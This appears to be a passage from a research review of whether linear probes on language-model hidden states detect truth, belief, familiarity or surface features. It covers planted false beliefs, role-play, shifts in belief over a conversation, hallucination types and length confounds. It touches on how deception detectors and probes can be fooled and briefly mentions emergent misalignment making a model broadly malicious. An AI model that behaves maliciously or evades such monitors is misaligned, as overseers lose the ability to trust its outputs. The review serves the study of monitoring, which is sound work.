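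They also designed a harder test, using the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. They planted 20 false and 20 true claims in the same model and added 20 facts they had not planted, for 60 topics in total. They then trained a probe to separate true from false on 59 of the topics and tested it on the last. The training labels marked the other planted falsehoods as false, so the probe could learn any feature those falsehoods had in common.

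| Type of planted falsehood | Example | Did the second probe detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | No |
| Event before the training data ends | Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Missed 3 of 5 |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Mostly yes |
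| Egregious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Mostly yes |

Even where the second probe succeeded, the model may still have believed the claim. Slocum and colleagues found that the probe was using features for hypothetical scenarios and for how normal a text seemed. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages, so the probe may have been detecting traces of how the model learned the falsehood. Errors that a model learns from ordinary human text might leave no such trace.

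The first probe's mistakes suggest that it could detect the truth only through what the model had learned. They are weaker evidence that a probe follows belief rather than truth when both signals are present. For an event after the training data ends, the model never learned the truth, so a probe could find only the model's belief. For the older events, the additional training may have overwritten the original knowledge or only suppressed it. By contrast, each of Lu's models had given the right answer to the same question in at least one sample.

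A different method supports the same conclusion. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of falsehoods, with the relevant claim in a marked field of the prompt before each document. They wanted the model to believe any new claim placed in that field. They then used a Jacobian lens to translate hidden states from the middle layers into words, and counted words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken". This requires no truth labels, so it avoids the question of which label a probe has learned.

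When the field contained a false claim, such words appeared often in the original model, but in the trained model they were about as rare as for a true claim. In models with a single planted falsehood, the words appeared for other false claims but not for the planted one. However, the trained model gave up its claims more easily under pressure than those models did, so the absence of internal doubt did not guarantee a firm belief.

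These experiments are somewhat circular, because researchers have to decide that a model holds a planted belief before they can test whether a probe reads it. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that finding out what a specially trained model believes is much the same problem as finding out what any model believes. In Slocum and colleagues' work, the results of the behavioural tests and the probes largely agreed for training but differed for prompting. The most convincing of 20 prompts also made the standard probe classify false claims as true, yet the prompted models often dropped those claims when challenged. The probe had followed what the model would assert at the time, which may not be what it would continue to believe.

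### Role-played beliefs

Language models can also assert falsehoods because they are playing a character. In one variation, Slocum and colleagues trained a model on chats that told it certain claims were false but asked it to pretend they were true. Without that instruction, the model no longer asserted the claims. If a probe reads belief, training a model to pretend should change the probe's output much less than planting a belief does.

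Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested this with 15 characters, including Darwin, Thucydides and generic people from various eras. For each character, they wrote 120 false claims the character would have believed, such as "a luminiferous aether transmits light", and 120 false claims on the same topics the character would have rejected. Their probes, trained on ordinary true and false statements, scored each claim on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones.

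With only a prompt describing a character, Llama 3.3 70B answered every question about its identity in character. But its truth representation barely changed, whether the model was given a prompt, biographical examples or further training on 300 in-character answers. The further training raised the score of the character's false beliefs by only 0.05.

Two deeper kinds of training had larger effects. Open Character Training teaches a model a written description of a character's outlook and then trains it on the character's reflections about itself. Emergent misalignment is a side effect in which training on narrowly harmful material, such as bad medical advice, makes a model malicious much more broadly. Sturgeon and colleagues compared the probe scores with how often the model stood by a false claim after a user objected, and how often it reasoned from the claim in a related question:

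| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Rise in probe score | Stands by the claim | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.124 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The bottom row involves different claims, and its probe score is for denials of historical atrocities and praise for those who committed them. The other two rows concern the characters' beliefs, so they are easier to compare. Shallow role-play barely changed the probe score or the model's commitment, as we would expect if the probe reads belief. But after Open Character Training, the model stood by the character's beliefs most of the time, while the probe score rose only an eighth of the way from false to true. Under the working definition of belief as endorsement when asked, the probe's score was closer to the truth than the model's beliefs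 were.

The probe score also modestly predicted which individual falsehoods a model would defend, even when the model was only playing a character. When challenged, models trained on answers in character stood by claims with a probe score one standard deviation below average about 7% of the time, and by those one standard deviation above average about 27% of the time. This pattern held for 14 of the 15 characters.

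The score can also move only slightly because the probe works poorly in that setting. Probes trained on plain text separated true from false statements in chat format at layer 56 of Llama, with an AUROC of 0.92, but were no better than chance at layers 24 to 30. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track how plausible or coherent a statement is rather than whether the model believes it.

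### Beliefs that shift during a conversation

A long conversation can shift a probe's scores much further than a character prompt did. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained logistic regression probes on Gemma 3 27B's hidden states at the word "Yes" or "No" in answers to factual questions. They then told the model that it was opposite day and gave it a couple of examples of reversed answers. On new science questions, the probe scored the wrong answers above the right ones.

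This resembles what Jayabahu found with allies and rivals. Outside opposite day, the true answer is also the one the model is supposed to give, and the probe had learned to detect the supposed answer rather than the true one. Lampinen and colleagues fixed this by adding opposite-day questions with true labels to the training data. The improved probe no longer depended on whether the prompt asked for true or reversed answers.

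They then replayed longer conversations to the model. In one, an AI gradually comes to describe itself as conscious. In another, it talks about the power of chakras and ends by calling itself a god. As these conversations went on, even the improved probe reversed its ranking of answers to questions about the conversation's topic, while its ranking of basic science facts hardly changed. The chakra conversation is the clearer evidence, because there is no agreed answer to whether a model is conscious. When two AIs argued for and against being conscious, the probe's scores shifted back and forth depending on which one was speaking.

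Gemma hadn't written any of these conversations, but the consciousness conversation had a similar effect when Gemma wrote its own replies. A science-fiction story that was clearly presented as a story had a much smaller effect. Smith and colleagues observed something comparable in behaviour. After a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, it was very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. This didn't happen when the prompt told Gemini to "pretend" to be Qwen. They conclude that a prompt can sometimes change what a model believes rather than make it lie.

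Presentation may therefore explain part of the difference between the two studies. A prompt to play Darwin is more obviously a request to act than a conversation where the assistant has already made strange claims in its own voice. The studies also used different models and measured different things, and a change that reverses the order of two answers may be small on a scale from typical false statements to typical true ones.

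More ordinary conversations can also affect a probe's scores. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) trained a probe on a model's first answers to trivia questions, froze it, and applied it to the answers the model gave after a second message from the user. That message might repeat the question, agree with the model, supply the correct answer, or insist on a wrong one. A probe that tracks truth should give a wrong answer a low score no matter how often the model repeats it.

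On Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's scores rose when the model stuck to a wrong answer. The original analysis found this rise in all 24 combinations of model and dataset, but it used the questions the probe was trained on. The probe had fitted those questions so closely that its scores for wrong answers were near zero and had little room to fall. Tran repeated the test on questions that were not in the probe's training data. When the user repeated the question, scores still rose by an average of 0.32 on Qwen2.5-7B, on a scale from 0 to 1, and by 0.20 on Llama-3-8B. The effect did not replicate on the other four models, and scores fell on two of them.

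Tran interprets the Qwen result as showing that the probe follows whichever answer the model keeps. That is only partly right, because scores also rose when the model switched to the correct answer and fell when a user talked it out of one, as they would if the probe tracked truth. The scores' rise when the model repeated a wrong answer counts against truth, but it doesn't fit self-judgement well either, because the model's own probability that its wrong answer was true, P(True), hardly changed when the user repeated the question.

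The gap between the probe and self-judgement was widest after users had argued for wrong answers. On Qwen2.5-7B, the AUROC of a probe trained before the argument began fell from 0.848 to 0.649, while that of P(True) went from 0.852 to 0.862. In that setting, asking the model whether it was right predicted correctness better than the probe did.

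## Does the probe detect truth, or the recall of something familiar?

A probe could also score well by detecting whether the model has retrieved something it learned about the subject of the question. Models are usually right about famous people and wrong about obscure ones, so successful retrieval is a good sign of a correct answer. But such a probe would catch only the errors a model makes by guessing, and would miss those it retrieves in the same way as facts.

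### How a model recalls a fact

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, worked out the steps of recall in two early models, GPT-2 and GPT-J. They used about 1,200 prompts per model, such as "Beats Music is owned by", and kept only prompts that the model completed correctly. They found three steps:

1. Early layers add information about the subject to the hidden state at the last token of its name. Most of this comes from the feed-forward parts of the layers, which process each token separately.
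2. Information about the relation ("is owned by") reaches the last token of the prompt.
3. Attention, the part of each layer that moves information between tokens, extracts the matching attribute ("Apple") from the subject's hidden state and brings it to the last token, where the model predicts the next word.

To see the first step, they translated hidden states into words. At the end of "Iron Man", GPT-2's top words included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". In the later layers, close to half of the top 50 words at this position appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. To test the other steps, they stopped the prompt's last token from attending to other parts of the prompt. Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking the rest of the prompt in earlier layers cut it by 35% to 45%.

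The details of factual recall vary between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in Qwen-based models, early attention contributes more than the feed-forward layers at the subject's last token.

The same process can produce a falsehood. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan et al., 2025) gives the example of Barack Obama, whose name often occurs near "Chicago" in training text. A model could use that association to answer "Chicago" to both "Barack Obama studied in the city of" and "Barack Obama was born in the city of". The paper counts the first answer as right and the second as wrong, since he was born in Honolulu. But the first is also wrong, because Obama taught in Chicago and studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts. The example works if "studied" is changed to "taught". The same association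 then produces one right answer and one wrong answer, and the hidden states may look much alike.

### Sorting errors by their dependence on the subject

Cheang and colleagues tested this idea on LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 with 12,293 prompts, each asking for a person's father, mother, spouse or birth date. For every answer, they blocked attention to the person's name and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed.

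Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P is the list of probabilities before blocking, Q is the list after it, and M is the average of the two, then

JS = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M).

With base-2 logarithms, this divergence is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if no word is possible in both lists. Suppose only two next words are possible. If blocking the name lowers the probability of the model's answer from 0.9 to 0.1, the divergence is 0.53. If it lowers the probability from 0.3 to 0.2, the divergence is only 0.01.

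The threshold was the average divergence for the model's correct answers. Cheang and colleagues called a wrong answer above the threshold an associated hallucination, because it depends strongly on the subject. They called the other wrong answers unassociated hallucinations. An example would be a guess that Brenda Johnston was born in Portland, made by a model that has learned nothing about her.

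| | LLaMA-3-8B | Mistral-7B-v0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Associated hallucinations | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Unassociated hallucinations | 7,381 | 7,655 |

Associated hallucinations made up 16% of LLaMA's errors overall, but they were much more common for famous people. Cheang and colleagues divided the subjects into three groups by monthly Wikipedia page views. In the least-viewed group, 5% of LLaMA's answers were correct, 1% were associated hallucinations and 94% were unassociated hallucinations. In the most-viewed group, the figures were 52%, 14% and 34%, so associated hallucinations made up about 29% of the errors. If people mostly ask about well-known subjects, this type of error may be more common in everyday use than in the dataset.

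### How well probes detect each type

Cheang and colleagues then trained separate detectors for the two types of error, using 1,000 correct and 1,000 wrong answers each time. They tested them on 200 of each and averaged the results over five random splits. These are the AUROCs for LLaMA-3-8B:

| Signal | Unassociated hallucinations | Associated hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the subject | 0.91 | 0.65 |
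| Attention from the last token to the subject | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Page views (last row) contain no information about the model or its answer, yet they separate correct answers from unassociated hallucinations almost as well as the probes do. On those errors, a probe could get most of its score by detecting how well known the person is. Page views don't help with associated hallucinations, and the probes do far worse on them. Results for Mistral were similar. Its last-token probe scored 0.92 on unassociated hallucinations and 0.63 on associated ones.

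An overall score would hide this weakness because most errors in the dataset are unassociated hallucinations, which are easier to detect. If one probe matched both of LLaMA's last-token AUROCs, 0.93 for unassociated and 0.69 for associated hallucinations, its AUROC on the natural mix of errors would be 0.84 × 0.93 + 0.16 × 0.69 = 0.89. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, the last-token detector caught 87% of unassociated hallucinations and wrongly flagged about 8% of correct answers. For associated hallucinations, it caught 60% and wrongly flagged 32% of correct answers.

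Training a model to decline questions also failed to separate associated hallucinations from facts. Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA to refuse 1,000 questions that had produced unassociated hallucinations, while keeping its answers to 1,000 questions it had got right. On new questions, it refused 82% of those that had led to unassociated hallucinations, but only 28% of those that had led to associated ones. That was about the same as the 29.5% it refused among questions it had previously answered correctly. Training on associated hallucinations instead raised the refusal rate on new examples of that type only to 33%.

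The first version of the paper, *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don’t Know* (2025), concluded that hidden states encode only patterns of recall and not truthfulness. In the version published in 2026, Cheang and colleagues make the weaker claim that hidden states mainly reflect recall. This fits the results better, because the last-token probe beat chance on associated hallucinations. Its 95% confidence interval was 0.66 to 0.72 for LLaMA and 0.61 to 0.65 for Mistral, while answer probability scored 0.49 and 0.46.

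That remaining signal could be evidence about the truth, but it could also come from elsewhere. The probe may have learned which of the four relations the model often gets wrong, as in the earlier example about film casts. Some of the signal is also available from the output. When Cheang and colleagues sampled five answers to each prompt, agreement between the answers gave an AUROC of 0.62 on associated hallucinations for both models.

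### What the labels build in

Some of these findings follow from how the study defines its groups. Cheang and colleagues classified hallucinations as associated when blocking attention to the subject changed the output, so attention to the subject matters for this group by definition, as they acknowledge. As an independent check, they corrupted the hidden states at the subject and at the last token. Both interventions had large effects on correct answers and associated hallucinations, and smaller effects on unassociated hallucinations. But the subject's hidden state affects the answer through attention, so corrupting that state is a fairly similar test to blocking attention to the subject.

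They also compared the hidden states without intervening, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two hidden states point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. At layer 25 of LLaMA, last-token hidden states had an average similarity of about 0.2 among correct answers and among associated hallucinations, but 0.5 among unassociated ones. When answers draw on the subject, their hidden states differ because the subjects differ, while the hidden states of guesses mostly reflect the shared wording of the prompts. This result makes the overlap between correct answers and associated hallucinations more convincing, although we might expect it in any groups chosen for how strongly the subject affects the output.

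The threshold may also have raised the detection scores. Every associated hallucination has a divergence above the average for correct answers, while correct answers fall on both sides of that average. Suppose half of the correct answers are below it and the other half are distributed just like the associated hallucinations. Ranking answers by divergence alone, with smaller values treated as more likely correct, would then give an AUROC of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 without using any information about the truth. That is higher than the last-token probe's 0.69. But the probe that read attention to the subject seems most likely to benefit from this difference, and it scored only 0.58, so the effect may be small. Comparing right and wrong answers with the same divergence would remove it.

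A wrong answer is also more likely to count as associated if the model gave it a high probability. As the example with two possible words shows, a probability of 0.9 can fall much further than one of 0.3. The model tends to give correct answers high probabilities too, which helps to explain why answer probability was useless for detecting these errors.

Finally, an answer can depend on a person's name without depending on anything the model learned about them. A model that has never encountered Brenda Johnston might guess that her father was also called Johnston, and blocking her name would change that guess. So some associated hallucinations may be inferences from the name rather than false memories.

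These problems don't undermine the practical finding that errors which depend strongly on the subject are much harder to detect. But the study doesn't establish that the models believe those errors, because they were never asked to judge their own answers.

### Features for known and unknown names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) give more direct evidence that models represent familiarity. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a hidden state into a few active features out of many thousands. They counted a basketball player, film, city or song as known if Gemma 2 got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

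Some features were active almost only on one group, whatever the type of subject. One was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another on the altered names "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The features that separated the groups best were in the middle layers.

These features also affect behaviour. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the "unknown" feature in Gemma 2 2B, the model refused almost every question about unfamiliar subjects, and it could be made to refuse one about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the "known" feature led it to invent facts about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. The "unknown" feature also reduced attention to the subject in the parts of the model that carry out the third step of recall, extracting attributes. So familiarity is a sign that recall has happened, and it also partly controls whether recall happens.

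But a model can recognise a subject and still be wrong about it. Ferrando and colleagues searched separately for features that distinguish correct from incorrect answers. The best one in a chat version of Gemma 2B had an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, it was active on phrases about missing information, such as a statement that the cause of a fire "remains under investigation".

Models can recognize names far more reliably than they can answer questions about them. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters on famous, obscure and invented names. Linear probes separated famous from invented names with an AUROC of at least 0.99 in every model. Yet under strict marking, the smallest model gave consistently correct answers about none of the 42 famous athletes, and the largest about 19. More lenient marking raised these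 numbers to 6 and 33. A probe that detected familiarity would have classified the smallest model's answers about famous athletes as correct, even though most were wrong.

Telling right answers from wrong ones was much harder within the famous group. The best probe scored 0.93, but results varied so much between models and marking schemes that Brzezinka calls this score suggestive rather than established. With only 42 athletes, a few different verdicts could change the result.

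In a follow-up, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026), Brzezinka used 1,200 real Polish names, grouped by Wikipedia page views, and 240 invented ones. A familiarity probe learned to separate the most popular names from the invented ones. In the largest of the four Polish models, the probe's score rose with page views, with a rank correlation of 0.57 (0 means no relationship and 1 means the same order). The model's accuracy also rose, from 6% for the least-viewed names to 68% for the most-viewed. In Qwen3-14B, which has no particular focus on Polish, the correlation was only 0.11.

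Further training on Polish text raised the correlation from 0.10 to 0.28 in one model and from 0.19 to 0.36 in another, which suggests that exposure to text helps create the familiarity signal. The signal also predicted errors after Brzezinka accounted for page views and the type of subject. But page views are only a rough measure of how often a name appears in training text, so the extra predictive value may still come from exposure.

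### When the answer is familiar

Every answer to a given question is about the same subject, so the model's familiarity with that subject can't help a probe choose among the answers. This may be one reason Xi and colleagues' probes did worse within questions than across them. However, one answer can be more familiar than another, and so can its connection to the subject.

Suppose a model names London as a birthplace 100 times and is right 70 times, and names smaller towns 100 times and is right 40 times. A probe that detects only whether the answer is London would have an AUROC of 0.65, even though it uses no information about the individual person. It would score all 30 wrong London answers above all 40 right answers that name smaller towns, because frequent answers are usually right.

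The same applies to pairs of names. Text about a person mostly connects them with things that are relevant to them, so a strong association between two names usually suggests that a statement linking them is true. This fails when the association is real but belongs to a different relation, as when a model gives Chicago as Obama's birthplace.

Many collections of true and false statements can't distinguish a probe that follows this rule from one that detects truth. One collection used to train truth probes includes the false statement that Palembang, an Indonesian city, is in the Dominican Republic. The two places rarely occur together, so a probe could label the statement false from their weak association alone. A model's own errors tend to be more plausible. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) built more realistic datasets in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* and only partly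 confirmed the earlier findings. Generalising to model-generated statements was still difficult.

How often a fact appears in training text may also affect whether a linear probe can read it. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) found that models were much more likely to represent a factual relation linearly, so that a linear function can map the subject to the answer, when the subjects and answers often occurred together in training text. Once the average frequency of these co-occurrences passed a threshold, a good linear representation was likely even early in training. Linear probes might therefore work best on the facts a model has seen most often, although the study didn't test correctness probes.

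Probes use more than familiarity with the subject. In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied 12 models on four sets of questions. They blocked information from the key words of each question and checked whether this changed a probe's verdict on the answer. When the verdict changed, the model was more often right and the subject was usually popular. When it didn't change, the subject was usually more obscure, and removing the whole question also made little difference.

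A probe can't determine whether "Columbia" is correct without some information about the question. If its verdict stays the same without that information, it must be using something in the answer. This could be a fuller claim, since models often reply in whole sentences, or it could be how common or plausible the answer is. Probes may therefore rely more on the answer's own features for obscure subjects, where there is little to recall. Luo and colleagues used this difference to improve detection. Combining a specialised probe for each case raised the AUROC for Llama-3-8B from 0.887 to 0.921 on questions about entities of varying popularity.

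Familiarity could also explain some of what looked like belief in Lu's results. Suppose a model tends to endorse both its right and wrong answers about famous films, and to reject both about obscure ones. The wrong answers it endorses would then come mostly from famous films, and the right answers it rejects mostly from obscure ones. A probe that detected only a film's familiarity would rank the endorsed wrong answers above the rejected right ones, as Lu's probes did. Lu's adjustments for token probability and length wouldn't necessarily remove this effect. Comparing conflict cases about equally well-known films would test for it more directly.

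### When the wording is unfamiliar

Researchers can also keep a statement's meaning fixed while making its text less familiar. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) took four sets of true and false statements, added typos and stray punctuation, changed the word order to resemble Yoda's speech in *Star Wars*, and translated the statements into French and Spanish. They also negated statements, which reverses their truth value.

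They measured unfamiliarity by perplexity, which is based on the average log probability a model assigns to each token. A perplexity of 10 means the text was about as hard for the model to predict as a choice among ten equally likely tokens at each step. For the OLMo models, whose training data is public, perplexity was closely related to how often the statement's word sequences appeared in that data.

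On the original version of the simplest set, two kinds of probe and P(True) all had AUROCs of at least 0.96 with Llama 3.1 8B. All three got worse as perplexity rose. Haller and colleagues trained new probes on each altered version, so the drop came from hidden states that separated true from false less clearly, not from probes meeting an unfamiliar type of text. The AUROC of P(True) fell faster than that of either probe, so the model's own judgement was even more sensitive to the changes.

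One possible reason is that altered text interferes with recall. If "Michael Joordan" activates a feature for unknown names, a typo in a name could prevent the model from retrieving anything about the subject, leaving a probe with little to read. The truth signal would then depend on recall but would not merely measure familiarity. The simplest set of statements gives some support for this distinction, because its true and false statements cover the same topics, such as cities and animals, so the familiarity of the subjects would not separate them nearly as well as the probe does.

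Several of the results don't fit a simple account based on familiarity:

- Translation reduced the AUROC sharply without measurably increasing perplexity.
- Negation changed neither perplexity nor the performance of the nonlinear probe.
- Topics with more familiar text were not more robust. Scores for US history fell sharply, while those for electrical engineering held up well.
- Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model tested, was the least robust, and the much smaller Gemma-3 4B was the most.

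A second test of familiarity found only small effects on probes. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) compared statements about well-known fictional things, such as Bikini Bottom from *SpongeBob SquarePants*, with statements about newly invented ones, such as a city called Norminsk. It tested whether treating such statements as true would make 21 models abandon real truths.

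In one version, they put 100 of these statements in the prompt and then asked about a true statement. When the prompt contained invented statements, the models stopped endorsing about half of the truths about cities that they had previously accepted, compared with 27% when it contained fictional ones. In the other version, they trained a new probe with the fictional or invented statements labelled as true. The typical share of truths that the probe no longer recognised was below 8% in every subject area, and the invented statements didn't always have the larger effect.

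The version with prompts is more demanding. The new probes were still trained on more than a thousand real truths about each subject, correctly labeled, which would have helped to keep other truths on the right side of the boundary. The prompts contained no such examples.

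## How much of a probe's score comes from the question, the length and the wording?

A model's familiarity with a subject helps predict whether it will answer correctly, but so do simpler features of the question and answer. Some topics are harder than others, a guess at a yes/no question is right half the time, and long solutions have more room for mistakes. In some datasets, the true answers also contain more words like "no" and "not". A probe can score well by detecting any of these features, even if it detects nothing about whether a particular answer is true.

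Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 geography questions right but only 20 of 100 history questions. A probe that recognises only the topic would have an AUROC of 0.80, although it gives every geography answer the same score.

### Predicting errors from the question alone

*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) measures how well a classifier can do with only the question. Seo and colleagues gave LLaMA-3-8B several sets of questions, marked its answers, and trained two small neural networks to predict the marks. One was an ordinary probe, which used LLaMA's hidden state just before it answered. The other used the output of a sentence encoder, a separate model that turns a sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The encoder has only 22.7 million parameters, so it can store few facts, and it has no access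 to LLaMA. They call the AUROC of the encoder-based network the Approximate Question-side Effect.

On ParaRel, a collection of about 25,000 factual prompts, the encoder reached 0.83 and the probe 0.89. LLaMA's accuracy on a given topic tended to be very high or very low, so recognising the topic was enough for a good prediction.

Incomplete answer keys add to the effect. ParaRel lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, so "mathematics" counts as wrong, although he was also a mathematician. Because many people have worked in more than one field, answers to this type of question often don't match the key, and a probe can learn this pattern.

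The form of the question also matters. On Mintaka, a set of trivia questions from crowd workers, LLaMA got 73% of yes/no questions right but only 40% of numerical ones.

To limit these shortcuts, Seo and colleagues removed certain types of question from some datasets and tested on topics that had not appeared in training. These are the AUROCs for LLaMA-3-8B:

| Dataset | Version | Encoder | Probe | Difference |
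|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | Original | 0.826 | 0.888 | 0.06 |
| ParaRel | New topics | 0.576 | 0.703 | 0.13 |
| Mintaka | Original | 0.667 | 0.771 | 0.10 |
| Mintaka | New topics, no yes/no or numerical questions | 0.616 | 0.728 | 0.11 |
| HotpotQA | Original | 0.701 | 0.806 | 0.10 |
| HotpotQA | No yes/no or two-option questions | 0.554 | 0.732 | 0.18 |
| Explain (long answers) | Original | 0.694 | 0.847 | 0.15 |
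| Explain (long answers) | New topics | 0.619 | 0.686 | 0.07 |

The paper also gives 0.684 for the encoder on the original HotpotQA, which would make that difference 0.12. The pattern was similar for the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA. On the original ParaRel, the encoder came within 0.03 of that model's probe.

Testing on new topics removes a shortcut, but it also gives the probe hidden states unlike those it learned from, and a probe can transfer badly even if it has learned something real. Part of the fall from 0.89 to 0.70 on ParaRel may come from this poor transfer. The HotpotQA comparison avoids the problem because it only removes some of the questions. There the encoder dropped to not much better than chance while the probe still scored 0.73, which is fairly good evidence that the probe was using more than the type of question.

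### The trouble with subtracting AUROCs

Seo and colleagues attribute the difference between the two scores to the model's awareness of its own knowledge. This assumes that the contributions of the question and the model add up to the probe's AUROC. They generally don't, because AUROC can't exceed 1. A signal that would add a lot to the score of a classifier that performs at chance adds much less to one that already scores 0.83.

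We can see how much this matters by making a different assumption. Suppose the question-side and model-side signals are independent among right answers and among wrong ones, and that each follows a bell curve with the same spread in both groups. Write each AUROC as Φ(z), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The best combination of the two signals then satisfies

z²(combined) = z²(question) + z²(model).

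On the original ParaRel, the probe's AUROC of 0.888 corresponds to z = 1.21, and the encoder's 0.826 to z = 0.94. Subtracting the squares and taking the square root leaves z = 0.77 for the model-side signal, which would have an AUROC of 0.78 on its own. On new topics, the same calculation gives an AUROC of 0.69.

By subtraction, the model-side contribution doubled on new topics, but by the bell-curve calculation it shrank. Seo and colleagues conclude from the subtraction that probes use more model-side information once the shortcuts are gone. Even the subtraction doesn't support this consistently, since the difference halved on Explain. The bell-curve calculation's independence assumption is unrealistic too, since a model knows more about some topics than others. But the calculation shows that a difference of 0.06 needn't mean that the hidden states contain almost nothing beyond the topic.

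The meaning of the encoder's score is also debatable. The encoder-based network learns from the labels which topics LLaMA in particular is bad at, much like the imagined probe that distrusts answers about films, and that is knowledge about the model. The encoder may also miss properties of the question that a larger one would catch, such as how famous a person is. The difference would then overstate what comes from the model. Seo and colleagues prefer their measure to a list of known shortcuts because nobody can be sure such a list is complete.

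Hidden states can add little when the baseline already includes more information. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) includes the category of each question in its baseline. Answer accuracy was 62%, 33% and 20% in the three categories, so the category alone was a strong predictor. Using hidden states improved the predictions by only 2.4 percentage points, which was within the variation between test sets, and made them 2.5 points worse for obscure questions.

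Difficulty had a similar effect in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*. A probe that read the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning on logic puzzles had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token confidence. But on another 1,164 puzzles, token confidence combined with simple features of the question predicted success about as well as the hidden states.

A probe can also use the answer's format as a shortcut. *From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu et al., 2026) compared 19 kinds of signal on seven datasets that included short answers, yes/no questions and multiple choice. Probes on raw hidden states were among the best when training and test questions came from the same dataset. They lost much of that advantage on other datasets, especially those with a different answer format, possibly because they had learned features specific to one task. Some simpler summaries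 of the model's internal signals and output probabilities transferred better.

### Removing length from a hidden state

Length is easier to study than topic because it is a single number. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model 444 programming tasks and tried to predict whether its first program for each would pass the tests. Prompt length in tokens predicted this with an AUROC of 0.657, while a probe on the hidden state at the end of the prompt scored 0.881.

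To find out how much of the probe's score came from prompt length, Di Cicco residualised the hidden states:

1. For each of the 2,560 numbers in the hidden state, fit a straight line that predicts it from prompt length, using only the training tasks.
2. Subtract the line's prediction from that number, in the training and test tasks alike.
3. Train and test the probe on the remainders.

If h is one entry of the hidden state and L is the prompt length, then h = a + bL + r, and the probe receives only the residual r. Its AUROC fell to 0.842, so most of the signal remained.

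Subtracting a straight-line fit removes only a linear effect. Suppose one entry is the square of the prompt length in hundreds of tokens, so that prompts of 100, 200 and 300 tokens give 1, 4 and 9. The best line predicts 0.67, 4.67 and 8.67, leaving remainders of 0.33, −0.67 and 0.33. These have no linear relation to length, but they still distinguish the medium prompt from the other two.

Such leftovers probably don't matter much here. Di Cicco also trained three kinds of nonlinear classifier on prompt length alone, and none scored above 0.657. If length in any form predicts success no better than that, its traces in the hidden states can't account for a score of 0.842.

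Other properties of the task could also account for some of the probe's score. The tasks ranged from easy to hard, and residualising on prompt length removes only the part of difficulty that varies linearly with length. A probe that recognised hard tasks would therefore keep most of its score. Training and testing within one level of difficulty would be a better check. The study also stopped every program at 1,024 tokens, so some tasks may have failed because they needed a long solution, and the probe may partly have predicted which tasks those were.

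Residualising can also remove too much. If hard tasks tend to have longer descriptions, subtracting the effect of length also removes some of the hidden state's information about difficulty. So the fall of 0.039 isn't a clean measure of how much the original probe relied on length.

### When the marking depends on length

Answer length is a bigger problem than prompt length because it can affect the labels. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, features of the solution's length predicted correctness on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with an AUROC of 0.687. Adding token confidence raised this to 0.731. Hidden states alone scored 0.745, and all the features together scored 0.797.

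But the solutions had a limit of 224 tokens. In a rerun on 600 other problems, 61% of solutions counted as correct under that limit. With 448 tokens, 94% of the solutions with a readable answer were correct. Many of the original "errors" were probably solutions cut off by the limit, so both the length features and the probe could score well by predicting which solutions would be long.

Token probabilities also depend on length. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks as the answer grows. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a two-token answer gets 0.81 and a ten-token answer gets 0.35. Averaging over tokens can instead favor long answers. Seo and colleagues give the example of answering a request to explain who Obama is with "Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone". The first words of the title have almost no probability, but the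 rest are nearly certain to follow them, so the average rises even though the answer is absurd.

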